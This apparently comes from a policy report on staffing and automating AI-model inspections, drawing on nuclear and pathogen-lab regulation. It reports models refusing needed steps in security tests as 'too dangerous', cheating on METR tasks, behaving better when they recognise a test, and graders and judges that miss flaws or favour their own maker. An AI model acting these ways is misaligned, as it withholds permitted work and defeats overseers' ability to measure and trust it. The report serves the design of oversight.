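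Embedded evaluators lack the legal position of the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) places at nuclear plants. Federal regulations require the operator to give residents office space and immediate access to the plant "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator's staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. An operator cannot choose its residents or offer them another contract. The NRC pays their salaries and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry, so the companies still fund the inspections.

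Resident inspectors can still become too close to the people they see every day, so the NRC limits them to seven years at one site. The limit forces inspectors to move several times in a career, often to rural areas where a partner may struggle to find work. The NRC has offered extra pay to attract and keep them. With each departure, the agency also loses someone who knows a particular plant's equipment and practices.

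Inspectors who work on site can still misjudge what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had known about warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging with rust and acid deposits, but had not recognised how serious they were. An AI inspector with full access to a developer's logs could make the same mistake, so resident inspectors need regular help from specialists.

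Resident inspectors would make little sense for most pathogen laboratories. Placing two at each of the 276 laboratories in the Select Agent Program would take 552 inspectors, ten times as many as the programme had in 2017, and many laboratories are too small to keep one busy. For ten AI developers, a regulator would need only 20 residents, plus the evaluators who supported them. Many of the residents could live in San Francisco or London and change companies without moving home. The regulator would find it hard to pay them enough and to obtain the legal right to place them, which no AI regulator appears to have.

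### How long borrowed experts should stay

Short placements protect evaluators' independence but limit what they can learn. An evaluator who needs two weeks to learn a developer's tools spends a third of a six-week placement doing so, but only about 4 per cent of a year-long one. Employees also need time to trust an evaluator, and may not volunteer awkward facts within six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which should help if the same people return.

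After several years in a long placement, an evaluator may have friends in the company and share its assumptions about which risks matter. In AI, the company may also be the evaluator's most likely next employer. Seven years is probably too long to spend at one AI developer. Two or three years would let an evaluator follow several generations of models, and the regulator could then move that person to another developer or back to its own testing team.

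The regulator must also obtain and keep what secondees and embedded evaluators learn. Secondees take their knowledge with them when they return to their home organisations, and an embedded evaluator's contract may bar them from sharing findings with officials. If the AI Office is to rely on embedded evaluations, it should insist on seeing the complete report, including any evidence the developer removed from the public version. Otherwise, a private organisation that cannot act on its findings may know more about a company than the AI Office does.

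UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's archives, which recorded the sites, equipment and people UNSCOM had investigated. A regulator can similarly preserve what borrowed experts learn by requiring them to keep notes in the regulator's systems and to work alongside their replacements before they leave. A one-month overlap adds about 8 per cent to the cost of a one-year placement, which is usually cheaper than having the next person start again.

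## Using automated tools to save inspectors' time

Software can reduce the hours that each inspection takes. It helps most with work that has a clear right answer, such as comparing two lists. But it also makes mistakes, so inspectors have to check its output.

### Which tasks software can take over

| Task | Pathogen laboratories | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | Can assist, by finding gaps and contradictions in a biosafety plan | Can assist, by searching policies, test reports and replies to information requests |
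| Checking records | Can do most of it, by comparing inventories, training dates and lists of approved staff | Can do most of it, by comparing model versions, test dates and numbers of runs |
| Running tests | Can assist, by recording air pressure, but an engineer must examine filters and seals | Can do most of it, once people have chosen and checked the tests |
| Interviewing | Can assist, by transcribing answers and comparing them with documents | Can assist in the same way |
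| Judging risk | Can assist a little, by finding similar past cases | Can assist, by picking out suspicious results |
| Deciding on enforcement | Cannot do it, but can list the options | Cannot do it, but can list the options |

Checking records is the easiest task to automate. Laboratory representatives complained to GAO that inspectors spent time matching nicknames in the records, such as "Rob", to registered names, such as "Robert". A simple program could match nearly all of these names in seconds and leave only the doubtful ones for an inspector to check.

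Software could also speed up vial counts, for example with barcodes. But GAO's experts thought that counting vials did little to prevent theft, and some of them said the Select Agent Program had paid too little attention to whether laboratory procedures were safe and effective. Automating the count would improve safety only if inspectors used the time saved for something more useful, such as watching scientists carry out a risky procedure. They could easily end up checking more records instead, because each check would take so little time.

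Enforcement is among the tasks least suited to automation. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts example violations into low, moderate and serious, and links them to enforcement options. Software could look up the options, but an inspector first has to decide how serious the violation is. An unlocked freezer may be one person's lapse or the laboratory's normal practice, and the inspector can usually find out which only by talking to the staff.

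### What the Select Agent Program's database has saved

In 2017 the Select Agent Program was replacing its old registry with a new database, eFSAP. Officials told GAO they hoped it would speed up registration amendments and reduce inspectors' workload, but did not say how many hours it would save. They also expected to use it to identify which inspection findings were associated with higher risk, as CDC's reviewers had recommended in 2015, but had no plan for when or how.

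Laboratories and inspectors both use eFSAP. The Federal Select Agent Program's *What is eFSAP?* promised laboratories less paperwork and faster answers to their requests. Slides from the program's *eFSAP and Entity Inspections* (2019) show that the system also holds inspection checklists, findings, the severity of each finding, and deadlines for laboratories to respond. Since January 2022, inspectors have been able to link a remote inspection to a later visit, according to the program's *eFSAP Updates* (2022).

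Inspection reports did come out sooner, but the eFSAP database cannot explain most of the improvement at CDC. After the delays of 2016, CDC issued at least 95 per cent of its reports on time in every year from 2017 to 2024, according to APHIS. The improvement therefore began while the programme was still introducing eFSAP, which gained major functions as late as September 2018. CDC had started analysing the causes of its delays in 2016 and was also hiring inspectors, and either could have led to the improvement.

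The database may have helped APHIS more, since APHIS's run of punctual years began in 2019. But the agency had also hired more inspectors by then, and the programme's on-time rate fell to 88 per cent in 2025, when the database was fully in place.

Amendments would be a better test, because officials had specifically hoped to process them faster. The programme does not seem to have published processing times from before and after the change. It drafted a survey of eFSAP users, but no results appear to be public. The savings could be large. If the database halved the time spent on amendments in the earlier example, each of the 42 inspectors would gain about 33 days a year.

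Remote inspections could save time too. If each member of a three-person team spent one day less on each of the 184 inspections, the teams would save 552 days a year, or the work of about four inspectors. An inspector can read training records from anywhere, but has to visit the laboratory to see whether people follow their training.

The programme has also studied whether laboratories without electronic records could keep their access, inventory and training records in eFSAP, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulated Entity Technology Evaluation Survey Instructions*. Software could then check those records before a visit. But the programme would then hold a detailed list of who keeps which pathogens and where, and would have to protect it as carefully as it expects laboratories to protect the pathogens.

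### How an automated evaluation runs

Evaluators of AI models can automate much more, because they test software. Many use *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute. According to its documentation, an evaluation has three main parts. A dataset contains the tasks, each with a correct answer or instructions for marking. A solver puts each task to the model, and may give it tools or several attempts. A scorer then marks the result, either by comparing it with the correct answer or by using another model to grade it. Inspect logs each run for people to review, and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

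*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows why people need to read the logs. The team, which included staff from AISI, CAISI and METR, ran 40 computer security challenges ten times each. The model had to find a hidden piece of text in each one, so software could mark all 400 attempts without help. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that the model had often refused to take important steps because they were "too dangerous".

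The researchers first tried to count refusals by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed many because models refuse in different ways. They then had another model read each transcript and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. A person labelled a sample so the team could check the model's sorting.

AI evaluations can involve more text than an inspector has time to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) reports that evaluation runs can take 100 million to a billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, per task. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words, which would take one person 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years, to read at 250 words a minute.

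### How often automated graders are wrong

Mohl and colleagues tested how well two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find flaws in evaluations by reading transcripts. The four kinds of flaw included tasks that a model could pass by guessing and tasks where it could find the answer without doing the work. In one set of tasks, for example, a model was supposed to run scientific code and describe the resulting graph, but it could read the graph's labels in the code instead.

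Human reviewers then graded 742 transcripts. The automated scanners caught between 17 and 93 per cent of the flawed transcripts, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. They passed between 84 and 97 per cent of the sound ones.

Even the low error rates implied by those second figures produce many false alarms, because most transcripts are sound. Suppose an evaluation produces 1,000 transcripts and the model found the answer improperly in 50 of them. The table applies the rates that Mohl and colleagues measured for this kind of flaw.

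| Scanner | Flawed transcripts found | Flawed transcripts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 15 | 152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 29 | 48 |
| Either of the two | 38 | 12 | 190 |

With GPT-5.4, about four in five alarms would be false. The scanner would still be useful, because reviewers would read 187 transcripts instead of 1,000. But a regulator could not fine a company based on an alarm alone, or assume that the other 813 transcripts were sound.

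Many of the errors came from missing context. In one set of tasks, some software was deliberately left out so that the model would have to install it, and the scanners reported the missing software as a fault. An experienced evaluator would know what the task was for. The human grades may contain mistakes too, since long transcripts are hard for people to judge and the reviewers could see the scanners' answers while they graded. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding those answers from reviewers where possible.

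### Automated auditors

Some tools also write the test as they run it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a free tool that uses two models to examine a third. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as a company hiding wrongdoing from its customers. An "auditor" model plays the users, simulates the tools and files, and can go back and try another approach if the first doesn't work. A "judge" model then scores the conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

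Anthropic's researchers used Petri to recreate in about 15 minutes an experiment that had taken them more than an afternoon to build by hand. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because by then they knew exactly what they wanted. In its first trial, Petri tested 14 models in 111 situations, which would have taken a small team months by hand.

Petri's judgements are less dependable. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy. Anthropic warns that the judge may miss subtle misbehaviour and flag harmless behaviour, and that its scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measures. A regulator could therefore use Petri to decide which model to examine first, but not to decide whether a model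 meets a legal standard.

The auditor can fail too. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the auditor, it confused itself with the model under test in about 10 per cent of conversations. The results can also depend on the background material the auditor receives, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). A regulator comparing two developers should therefore give the auditor the same material for both and keep a record of it.

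### Where experts are still needed

AI agents can already do some of the research behind an evaluation. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated ten failures they had been assigned. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents did all the engineering for research questions taken from unpublished conference papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

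Two rejected results are not much evidence, and Anthropic was reporting on its own system, but the difference is plausible. An agent with a defined target can measure its progress, while open-ended research requires someone to decide what would count as a convincing answer. Anthropic found a similar limit in Petri in 2025, when models were good at varying a situation but poor at inventing realistic ones. An inspectorate could let agents build and run tests while its experts choose what to test and judge whether the results are meaningful.

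METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one such decision. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Software can help find the runs in which a model cheated, but how to score them depends on what the regulator wants to know. A run in which the model found a shortcut should not count as a success if the regulator is asking whether the model can do a week of honest engineering, but it may be the most important result if the regulator is asking whether the model can get around safeguards. An inspector should therefore decide how to treat cheating before seeing the scores, and report how much the result would change under another rule.

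### When a model recognises a test

People tend to follow rules more carefully while an inspector is watching, which is one reason to visit laboratories unannounced. Similarly, AI models that recognise a test may look safer than they are in ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026).

Small details in an automated test can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Some of Petri's messages had dates from 2024, although the models being tested were trained on later material. Its simulated users were 233 times as likely as real people to use the word "curious". In another well-known evaluation, researchers discovered only afterwards that error messages had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark".

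To remedy this, Anthropic rewrote the descriptions of the situations and added a model that checked the auditor's messages and sent back unrealistic ones. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that had said so in 20 of 100 conversations would now do so in about 11. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes affected that.

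More realistic tests can also be harder to interpret. When Anthropic made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, some models missed them altogether. A lower misbehaviour score might mean only that the model missed the opportunity, so someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

Other teams have moved the tests closer to real use. AISI built an addition to Petri that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. A later add-on to Petri runs the model with the instructions and software that its developer actually uses. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses *continuation audits*, in which the auditor continues from a transcript of real coding work.

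Examining records of a model's ordinary use would be the closest a regulator could come to an unannounced visit. The regulator would need rules to protect users' privacy, and the records would cover only situations that had already arisen. Staged tests would therefore complement the records, and a large difference in the model's behavior between the two would be a good reason to investigate.

### The staffing example with automation

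In the earlier example, the regulator needed 55 evaluators to carry out 60 evaluations a year, each taking 120 days of work. Suppose software does half of that work, and checking the software adds 20 days to each evaluation. Each evaluation would then take 80 days, and the regulator would need about 36 evaluators.

The 20 days are an assumption, but it seems reasonable given the scanner figures. If an evaluation produced 1,000 short transcripts, reviewers could read the 187 that GPT-5.4 flagged and a random sample of 75 of the rest. Mohl and colleagues calculated that reviewers who find no flaws in 75 transcripts can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all those they sampled from are flawed. At half an hour each, the 262 transcripts would take about 16 working days. The other four days would be for checking the grader and repeating a few tests.

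| Assumptions | Days of work a year | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | 7,200 | 55 |
| Half the work automated, with no checking | 3,600 | 27 |
| Half automated, 20 days of checking per evaluation | 4,800 | 36 |
| Half automated, 40 days of checking | 6,000 | 45 |
| Half automated, 60 days of checking | 7,200 | 55 |
| A quarter automated, 20 days of checking | 6,600 | 50 |
| Half automated, 20 days of checking, ten evaluations of each developer instead of six | 8,000 | 61 |

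The savings disappear if checking takes 60 days or if the regulator uses the software to run many more evaluations, although in the second case the public would get more testing for its money. The calculation leaves out the engineers who maintain the software and the cost of running the models. It also assumes that automation removes ordinary work, while the work that remains needs the most experienced people. A regulator with 36 evaluators might therefore have to pay more for each of them, and would need another way to train recruits, who used to learn by running simple tests.

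Reducing the staff from 55 to 36 immediately would be risky. In the earlier example of five releases within six weeks, the tools would reduce the regulator's need from the equivalent of 40 full-time evaluators to about 27. A staff of 36 would provide the equivalent of only about 22, while the full staff of 55 would provide 33, enough to avoid delays. Until the regulator knows how much checking its tools need, it should use the time it saves for busy periods and research.

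### Depending on tools from the companies under inspection

Much of the best software for testing AI models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic says that AISI made Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results. Nothing suggests that Anthropic rigged the test, but a regulator would have trouble defending a fine against OpenAI that was based on Anthropic's software.

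Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool is independent of any AI company. The code is open, so anyone can look for a hidden bias. But the auditor and the judge are usually still commercial models. In the first trial, GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models better scores than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were mostly similar to theirs. Anthropic reduced the effect by averaging the scores of five judges from three companies. A regulator could also exclude any judge made by the company under inspection.

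A developer can update or withdraw a model that the regulator uses as a grader. Dubois and colleagues advise checking a grader again whenever its underlying model changes, so an update could force the regulator to repeat that check in the middle of an investigation. The regulator could avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, even if that model were slightly less capable. This would also prevent developers from seeing its unpublished tests, which might happen if the regulator sent the tests to a commercial service.

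Developers can also train their models to pass published tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible and make them transparent, but also to protect the criteria against gaming. A regulator can do both by publishing its software and general methods while keeping some of its tasks secret and replacing them regularly. Experts have to write those tasks, so automation will not reduce this part of the work much.

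Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise documents that are too sensitive for a company to share. This could give auditors some information about material they would otherwise never see. But if the company supplies the summarising model, inspectors have to trust that its summaries include the awkward parts. They should at least be able to test the model on documents they already know, and to read a random sample of the originals on the company's premises.
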